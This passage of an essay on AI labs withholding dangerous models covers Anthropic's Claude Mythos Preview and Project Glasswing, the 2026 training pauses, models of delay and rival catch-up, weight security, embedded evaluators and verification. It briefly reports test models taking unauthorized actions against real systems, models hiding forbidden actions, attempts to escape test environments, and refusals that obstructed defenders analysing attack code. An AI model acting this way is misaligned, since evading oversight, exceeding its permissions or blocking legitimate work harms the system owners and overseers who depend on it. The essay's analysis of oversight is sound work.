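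Motives are also hard to separate. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarizes a case study that attributes Nixon's decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. When several causes favor the same decision, a single case cannot show which were necessary.

Finally, a delay can look like a refusal. By the end of 2024, geoengineering had not gone beyond modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it, because the damage from warming is not yet very great. But in April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulfur dioxide over Mexico, hoping they would burst and begin to cool the planet, according to Noema's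 *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. It may take decades to learn whether governments have rejected geoengineering or are only waiting until they need it more.

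## What have AI companies held back, and for how long?

Google and Facebook both built software that could identify strangers by their faces, and for years neither company sold it. At a conference in 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that as far as he knew it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He feared that people would use it for very bad purposes as well as good ones. Facebook's engineers kept experimenting in private. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, has described a 2017 demonstration in which one of them strapped a phone to the brim of his cap and it said the names of colleagues as he looked at them.

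Google and Facebook withheld only the tool for identifying strangers and still used face recognition for other purposes. Google Photos sorted users' pictures by the people in them. Facebook suggested which friends to tag until 2021, when it announced that it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

Smaller companies soon supplied it. In 2016 a Russian firm launched FindFace, which matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. In January 2020 Hill revealed that Clearview AI, a little-known New York start-up, had copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other websites and was selling searches to the police. Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop taking pictures from their sites, but by then hundreds of police agencies had tried its service.

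The big companies' restraint probably delayed the product by several years, since they had the photographs and the engineers long before Clearview did. It couldn't prevent the product, because the photographs and much of the research were public. Google and Facebook also had more to lose than Clearview. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over its tagging feature alone, while Clearview was an unknown start-up with no reputation to protect. As in the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious company decided for everyone, though here it also stood to make money.

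### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model, also called weights) compared with the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

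OpenAI kept using the full model for its own research in the meantime and shared it with a few outside groups. Researchers at Cornell University tested how credible readers found its text, and OpenAI trained a detector that recognized about 95% of it. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had planned to do the same in June but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

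OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model. The delay may have helped, but it seems more likely that the danger was small, because the Brown graduates' version had been free to download for more than two months without any known disaster.

OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and from 2020 sold access to it over the internet instead. A company that sells access this way can monitor what customers ask for, refuse some requests and cut people off, none of which is possible once anyone can download the weights. Most later cases of withholding depend on this arrangement, because it lets a company hold back some of a model's abilities while selling the rest.

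### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to publish them. He reasoned that a better understanding of how AI works could also help people build more powerful AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to keep asking whether an idea was safe to share.

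Two years later MIRI's leaders reported that this research had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. By early 2024 the institute had turned mostly to policy and public argument. It had no product, so it gave up little income by withholding its research, but other researchers could not build on the work or point out its mistakes.

MIRI's policy seems to have kept its results private, and nobody is known to have leaked anything important. This is weak evidence about whether a company could keep a valuable result secret, because MIRI was small, its staff believed in the policy, and its secrets may not have been worth stealing.

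### Why Anthropic did not sell Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that its managers thought too dangerous to sell to everyone. According to the model's safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, because it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. The review examined alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers intend. The model passed, and Anthropic released an early version internally on 24 February, before the public had heard of it.

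The public learned of the model sooner than Anthropic had planned because a draft announcement leaked through a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned that such models would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after its staff had started using it.

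Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it could find zero-day vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them, largely without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

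Anthropic reported these flaws to the people who maintain the software, whereas an intelligence agency might have kept some of them secret. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, the company published only hashes, so that it could later prove it had known the details in April.

Project Glasswing gave the model to organizations that could use it for defence. Eleven partners joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

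Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the new model. The company applied the policy to the model and concluded that such risks remained low. It judged that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if the model went on general sale, though with substantial uncertainty. Managers withheld the model on their own judgement, and a footnote states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

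### What Anthropic kept using

Customers who were not partners could use only Anthropic's weaker Claude Opus models, while Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Staff used it to search for flaws, and Anthropic monitored how much it contributed to the company's AI research. Anthropic concluded that the model did not yet speed up that research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

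Keeping a model from customers protects against misuse by them, but does much less to prevent the model itself from causing harm, since an AI company gives its own models access to its code and computers. In rare cases Anthropic had seen its models take clearly forbidden actions, and in even rarer cases they seemed to hide having done so. Anthropic rated the overall risk from such behaviour as very low but higher than for previous models. It also discovered some weaknesses in its safety checks only after staff had been using the model.

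Mythos Preview was a case of withholding, quite unlike Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons.

### How comparable models reached the public

Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It didn't do so, but on 9 June it released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed and which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

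| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands access to about 150 more organizations | 98 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; partners get Mythos 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models after a government order | 108 |
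| 1 July | Customers regain access to Fable 5 | 127 |

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user got a notice. The classifiers covered three areas:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers

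Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too strict, so they also caught harmless questions, but more than 95% of sessions triggered none of them. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a way of wording any request so that it gets past the safeguards) and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

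For its own reasons, the government then issued an export-control order on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The order was the only outside restriction on Anthropic's own use of the models during the episode.

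By November, it had become normal to release each new model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy with safeguards in place. Security teams and life scientists have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic vets them.

Anthropic's own scientists did not have to wait for such a programme. Anthropic says that by June they had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Meanwhile, most of the public's questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model. The restriction was reasonable because the skills for designing a gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus, but it gave Anthropic an advantage over customers working in the same field.

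### When rivals caught up

In April Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have models with similar hacking abilities. The clearest evidence that they did is GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and six months after the company announced it.

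OpenAI may have been about as close. On a test of hacking skill, its GPT-6 Cyber model scored 61%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic, which reported these figures, warns that each company's score is based on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* quotes an earlier claim by Anthropic that the hacking ability that prompted the June order was already available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even if the claim is right, it concerns one fairly simple task and doesn't show that the two models were equal.

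Defenders therefore had a head start of perhaps six months, during which they found many flaws. How much safer this made people depends on how quickly software makers fixed the flaws and users installed the fixes, and EternalBlue showed how slow users can be. Still, Anthropic only needed to delay attackers long enough for defenders to act first, not to keep the capability secret for years. This was a much more modest aim than the physicists had in 1940.

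The delay also cost Anthropic something. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, after models under test had gone beyond their instructions and taken unauthorized actions against real computer systems. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks in August. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

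Both companies paused work on models that weren't yet on sale, so customers lost nothing, and used the time to change how they run tests. OpenAI added monitoring that is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and stops the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks a model when it appears to be trying to escape its test environment.

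More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than separate decisions after each incident. His complaint is fair, because each company chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again.

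### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Three months later, Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may wait longer if progress by January is not good enough.

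The essay also described other measures, which are easy to confuse with the training delay.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The main training run for its next model | Research, and sales of existing models |
| Pause in general releases until its misuse classifiers improve | New frontier models, from the public | Use them internally |
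| Limited internal deployment of one frontier model | Full use by its own staff | Restricted use and further testing |
| Experimental 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier | Use of the new model in research to make future models more capable | Use it for other work |

Most of the earlier measures restricted customers, but those in the last two rows restrict Anthropic. The 14-day wait is meant as a small first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as an experiment. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) that the wait could become longer. It is currently much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require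 of every frontier lab.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay, and the training run can then use whatever researchers have learned.

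The 14-day wait looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is presumably longer because more generations of models would have to wait before that point. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a model of events that have not happened yet, so they are best read as a rough comparison between the measures.

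Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland may both be right. A model that comes out six weeks late can lose customers to a competitor, even if the delay barely changes when the world reaches dangerous capabilities. So any business Anthropic loses is a poor measure of how much safer the delay makes anyone else.

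### Is it marketing?

Since at least 2019, critics have suspected AI companies of calling their models dangerous to advertise them. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to check the work. The suspicion is natural, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good.

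Anthropic had more at stake by the time it delayed its next model. The announcement came 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, then rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm, but a single morning's trading is weak evidence, and it doesn't show why Anthropic made the decision.

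A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a more specific doubt. The commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it would give up almost nothing by pausing. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had described it so publicly. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. These are reasonable guesses, but none of the commenters claimed to know Anthropic's training schedule.

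Amodei defended Anthropic in October by posting a list of nine decisions that he says cost it money or delayed its work. He was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The list includes the delay to Anthropic's Mythos-class models and biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against the company. Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better, Constantin reported. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

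In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that good practices are supposed to attract recruits and customers, so that other companies have to copy them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. If this works, a measure can be good for both marketing and safety. But this strategy also gives a company a reason to prefer measures that look impressive and cost little.

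The accusation that companies withhold models as marketing is weakest for Mythos Preview. The flaws it found were real, and the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed them. Competitors such as Google and Microsoft used the model and would have had little reason to exaggerate its abilities. Anthropic probably also had commercial reasons to go slowly. In June it rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure whether it had enough computing capacity, so it might have struggled to serve everyone in April. If so, it lost less revenue by withholding Mythos Preview, but releasing the model would have been no less dangerous.

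The training delay is much harder to check, because outsiders cannot see a training run that has not started. Anthropic has let a few outside evaluators, including the research group METR, work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and they may be able to confirm some of it. Accounts from staff also suggest that the fear is at least partly sincere. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reports that people at both companies worry about models they have built but not released.

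## Could frontier AI labs copy these arrangements?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could copy some of the older arrangements fairly easily, especially delayed publication and outside inspection. Destroying a model or handing it to a separate custodian would be harder and would probably achieve less. If rivals don't hold back too, a lab that waits loses most of the benefit within months.

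### Delaying papers and deleting models

Gregory Breit's censorship worked in 1940 partly because physicists could postpone publication without giving up credit. A lab can let its researchers do the same by posting a hash of a result to establish its date, as Anthropic already does for unfixed software flaws, and publishing the paper later. But the delay only limits what outsiders can do. The lab can still use the result to build its next model, much as the physicists went on to build a bomb.

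A lab could destroy a model's weights in minutes, but it would still have the code, the training data and the staff, so it could train a similar model for the price of the computing. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether it had kept a copy, because nobody can account for files the way inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium.

The conversion of Fort Detrick may be a better precedent than the burning of its stocks. A lab's closest equivalent to the converted buildings is its computing capacity. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could make labs use a fixed share of that capacity to serve customers, which would leave less for training.

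A lab also can't easily cut the dangerous part out of a general-purpose model, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it. The Army, by contrast, could burn its anthrax and keep its vaccine research. Anthropic puts classifiers around the models it sells to everyone, but the dangerous ability stays in the weights. If it deleted the weights, it would also lose a product that people pay for, which is much more than the generals gave up in 1969.

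### Custody and the decision to use a model

The Atomic Energy Commission could keep bombs away from the Air Force because nobody needed them from day to day. But a lab's staff use new models constantly, partly to write code and run experiments for the next model. In principle, a separate body could hold one of two keys that staff need to load a model's weights. However, presidents gave up civilian custody of the bombs within about four years because it was slow, and a lab with competitors a few months behind would be under pressure every week to give up a similar arrangement.

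Labs could more realistically give the decision to a body outside the team that benefits. The board that reviews software flaws for the American government is a weak model, since several of its members want to use the flaws. Anthropic has gone further in one respect, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

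Public shareholders have almost no power to make Anthropic release a model, which removes one source of pressure, but they also can't stop the founders from making a mistake. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their vote, so they have less to gain personally from a high share price. The founders still need revenue to pay for computing, and they want to stay ahead. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

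The trust's main weakness for this purpose is that choosing directors gives it only indirect control over what happens to a model. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. Directors who objected a month later could have stopped further use, but could not have undone what staff had already learned from it. A small panel without shares, whose approval was required for each internal deployment, would suit this purpose better.

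### What one lab's delay can buy

Suppose that a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and withholds a dangerous model for six months. If the rival releases an equivalent as soon as it has one, the public gets the capability after three months. The delay is the shortest of the leader's waiting period, w, and the times until each rival releases, r₁, r₂ and so on:

delay = min(w, r₁, r₂, …)

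The table adds a second rival, five months behind the leader.

| Who waits six months after building the model | When the public gets the capability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | At once |
| The leader | Month 3, from the first rival |
| The leader and the first rival | Month 5, from the second rival |
| All three | Month 6, from the leader |

If the leading lab withholds a model for six months and a rival releases a similar one after three, the leader loses customers for the last three months with almost no benefit to anyone's safety. The delay may not provide even three months of benefit if announcing it persuades the rival to hurry. If the leader's staff use the model to build the next one in the meantime, the lab may also be further ahead after six months than it was at the start. The public would then face a larger jump in capability when the lab released something.

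Withholding a model might buy slightly more time, because rivals partly catch up by distillation, training their own models on a better model's answers, and they can't distil a model they can't use. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The lab in the example should therefore estimate its lead over a rival that cannot copy from it.

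In 2026 the closest thing to a common rule was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The biologists of 1974 also policed themselves, but hardly anyone lost money by waiting. When a model is worth billions, a voluntary accord gives a lab little assurance that its competitors will hold back.

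### Who does withholding delay?

Labs usually justify withholding by saying it gives defenders time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models mathematically when that argument works. In the model, a lab already has a dual-use AI system and has to choose how to release it. If the lab restricts access, skilled adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute, and so can defenders, who are spread across many organizations. Opportunists mostly act only if the tools are easy to get.

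Each group's search for a substitute includes building one, stealing one or finding a foreign model. Commey assumes that a group has a constant rate of success, λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The model gives less weight to later years, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35. The discounted time that a group spends with the capability is then:

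A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This comes to 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Restriction gives skilled adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Something like this happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused to handle real attack code, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2 on their own computers. Safeguards obstructed the defenders at a bad moment, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

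A lab can try to avoid the problem by giving selected defenders early access. For that to help, they have to deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline μ of 2.5, defenders take about five months on average, and a six-month head start works about 60% of the time. If adversaries need only three months on average, the success rate falls to 37%. Extending the head start to two years then raises it to just 38%, because adversaries who beat the defenders usually do so early.

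Commey compared four policies at the baseline and at 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Higher welfare is better, so the least negative number wins.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publish the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Keep access under the lab's control | −1.459 | 18.3% |
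| Publish the weights at once, with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on inputs that Commey chose for illustration, so they are not probabilities. The share for controlled access varies from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how wide the input ranges are. Controlled access comes out ahead mostly when opportunists would do a lot of damage and skilled adversaries are slow to find substitutes. The best head start at the baseline is 1.72 years, but the model caps head starts at two years, so that figure shouldn't guide anyone.

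The ranking also doesn't transfer directly to Anthropic. Project Glasswing resembled the first half of the defenders-first policy, but Anthropic then sold guarded access and never published the weights. The model has no term for what a lab does with its own AI while everyone else waits. The more useful lesson from the model is that a lab should name the groups it expects to delay and estimate how soon each could get the capability elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured some of what that estimate requires. In July 2026 it found that the best models with public weights performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

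Commey adds that a lab earns money from controlled access whether or not the control makes anyone safer. Keeping weights private while selling access is therefore weak evidence that the lab is sacrificing anything. Keeping a finished model off the market is better evidence, and declining to use it internally would be better still.

### Can a lab keep its weights from thieves?

Withholding a model does little good if somebody steals it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels according to which attackers a lab at each level could probably stop.

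| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who try their luck |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the target is a top priority |

The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against nation states. If so, they fall short of the fifth level and probably the fourth.

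Two incidents from October 2026 test the lower levels. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anybody had accessed its weights.

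Neither case shows that a thief could take a model. Business systems are usually easier to enter than the ones that hold a company's most valuable files. But Cathedral is a start-up, and a state agency could spend years on the same target. If the accusation in the OpenAI case is true, it shows that an insider may want plans and conversations as well as weights. Protecting the weights would not protect those.

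### The case against secrecy

Citing the atomic bomb projects, the philosopher Toby Ord rejects some people's hope that a leading lab could race ahead in secret, stop just before its AI became dangerous, and use its lead to work on safety. As Hatz summarizes his argument, even a lab with security like that of Los Alamos would leak key ideas about as fast as the American and British programmes did. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

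The comparison may make the labs' task look easier than it is. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn stolen plans into a bomb, but someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it. Leaked ideas take longer to use because a rival still has to train a model with them, but either kind of leak could erase a lead of a few months.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied early proposals for international control of atomic energy, object that secrecy can severely damage an organization's own deliberation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. The CIA's silence about its poisons during Nixon's review is an example of the damage to deliberation. On trust, Zaidi and Dafoe count excessive secrecy among the reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. If a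 lab hides how capable its models are, its rivals and other governments may likewise assume the worst.

Successful secrecy might be worse than a leak, because a lab that kept a very powerful model to itself and used it would give a few people an advantage that nobody else could match. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He pointed to their data centres, expertise and influence over enormous numbers of users. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that powerful AI could let someone seize power quickly or in secret.

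A lab could promise not to abuse its position, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why others might not believe it. They write about whether the United States could reassure other countries, but much of their reasoning applies to companies. A promise made today is weak evidence of what the holder will do once it is far stronger and the old penalties look trivial. The people in charge may also be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure how much power AI will bring. In the hardest case, they see more promise in arrangements that make abuse difficult or impossible than in ones that only penalize it.

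The objections are strongest against keeping secrets from everybody, and they are a good reason to let some outsiders see what a lab is withholding. They don't mean that labs should publish everything, and Anthropic has a fair point that some details of its safety work would help criminals.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, like METR's team at Anthropic, can study a lab from the inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses some of the worst risks. The lab may have been using the model for months by then, and much of the risk depends on how well the lab monitors its own systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was the main driver of the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a test just before release would have come too late. Apollo hopes to do this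 work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on who does it.

The METR team started in October and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Readers will not always be able to tell whether Anthropic required a redaction because the finding was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

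Another objection is that the lab pays its evaluator. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. That rule is sensible, but an evaluator building a billion-dollar business may still hesitate to upset its client. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

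Each evaluator is also another insider who could leak something, but six more people add little risk at a company that has hired thousands. They could notice problems that staff have stopped seeing, though they need to know where to look. An inspector who had never heard of the CIA's vault would have missed the toxin too.

### Reviewing results that nobody publishes

Evaluators mostly examine models and company practices. Someone also has to check research that a lab withholds, because secret results can be wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure between secrecy and full publication, with a procedure for settling disputes about information hazards. Independent reviewers could then check a claim even if the public never saw the details.

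Such checks seem to be rare even for published work. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone. The full study will have at least 30 papers and a second coder.

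A lab could reasonably object that review gives more people access to a dangerous result, and any of them might decide to release it. The best-qualified reviewers may also work for competitors. And the first lab to accept stricter review would take on burdens that its rivals avoid, which Navaie recognizes as a coordination problem. Review looks most worthwhile when a lab relies on a secret result to claim that a model is safe, because a mistake could hurt people who had no chance to question the result.

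### Verifying limits on research

An agreement to stop certain AI research would go further than any of these checks and would need a way to catch cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, automated code reviews, limits on what chips can run, and auditors stationed at labs. The auditors have a good precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Commission can also order a plant to shut down, a power METR doesn't have over AI models.

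AI research is harder to detect than a nuclear plant. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and there is no known way to reliably find every cluster that small. Cheating on a large scale would be easier to detect, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a lab has to test them on far more chips. It also helps inspectors that fairly few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the frontier, but this would help less if AI systems took over the research, since they are easy to copy and hide.

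Several of the methods would require close surveillance of researchers, some don't work reliably yet, and others have a mixed history. Scher suggests that leaders should tell everyone that compliance matters, and cites the CIA director's 1973 order to report improper activities. That order took two years to turn up the shellfish toxin. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice, but none has ever done so. A ban that was hard to verify might still reduce research a great deal, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that research effort could fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

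### Pacing by law

Only a law can bind every American lab at once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to airliners and wanted the government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. By November he wanted that power to cover internal training and deployment too. This change matters because a rule about releases doesn't restrain a lab that keeps its best model for itself.

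AI Futures Project describes four ways for the government to slow the frontier.

| Rule | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Pause development by making labs use all their computing to serve customers | Labs could generate training data beforehand, and people could still improve efficiency |
| Require, for example, 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that labs publish | It slows progress most at low capability levels, when time is less valuable |
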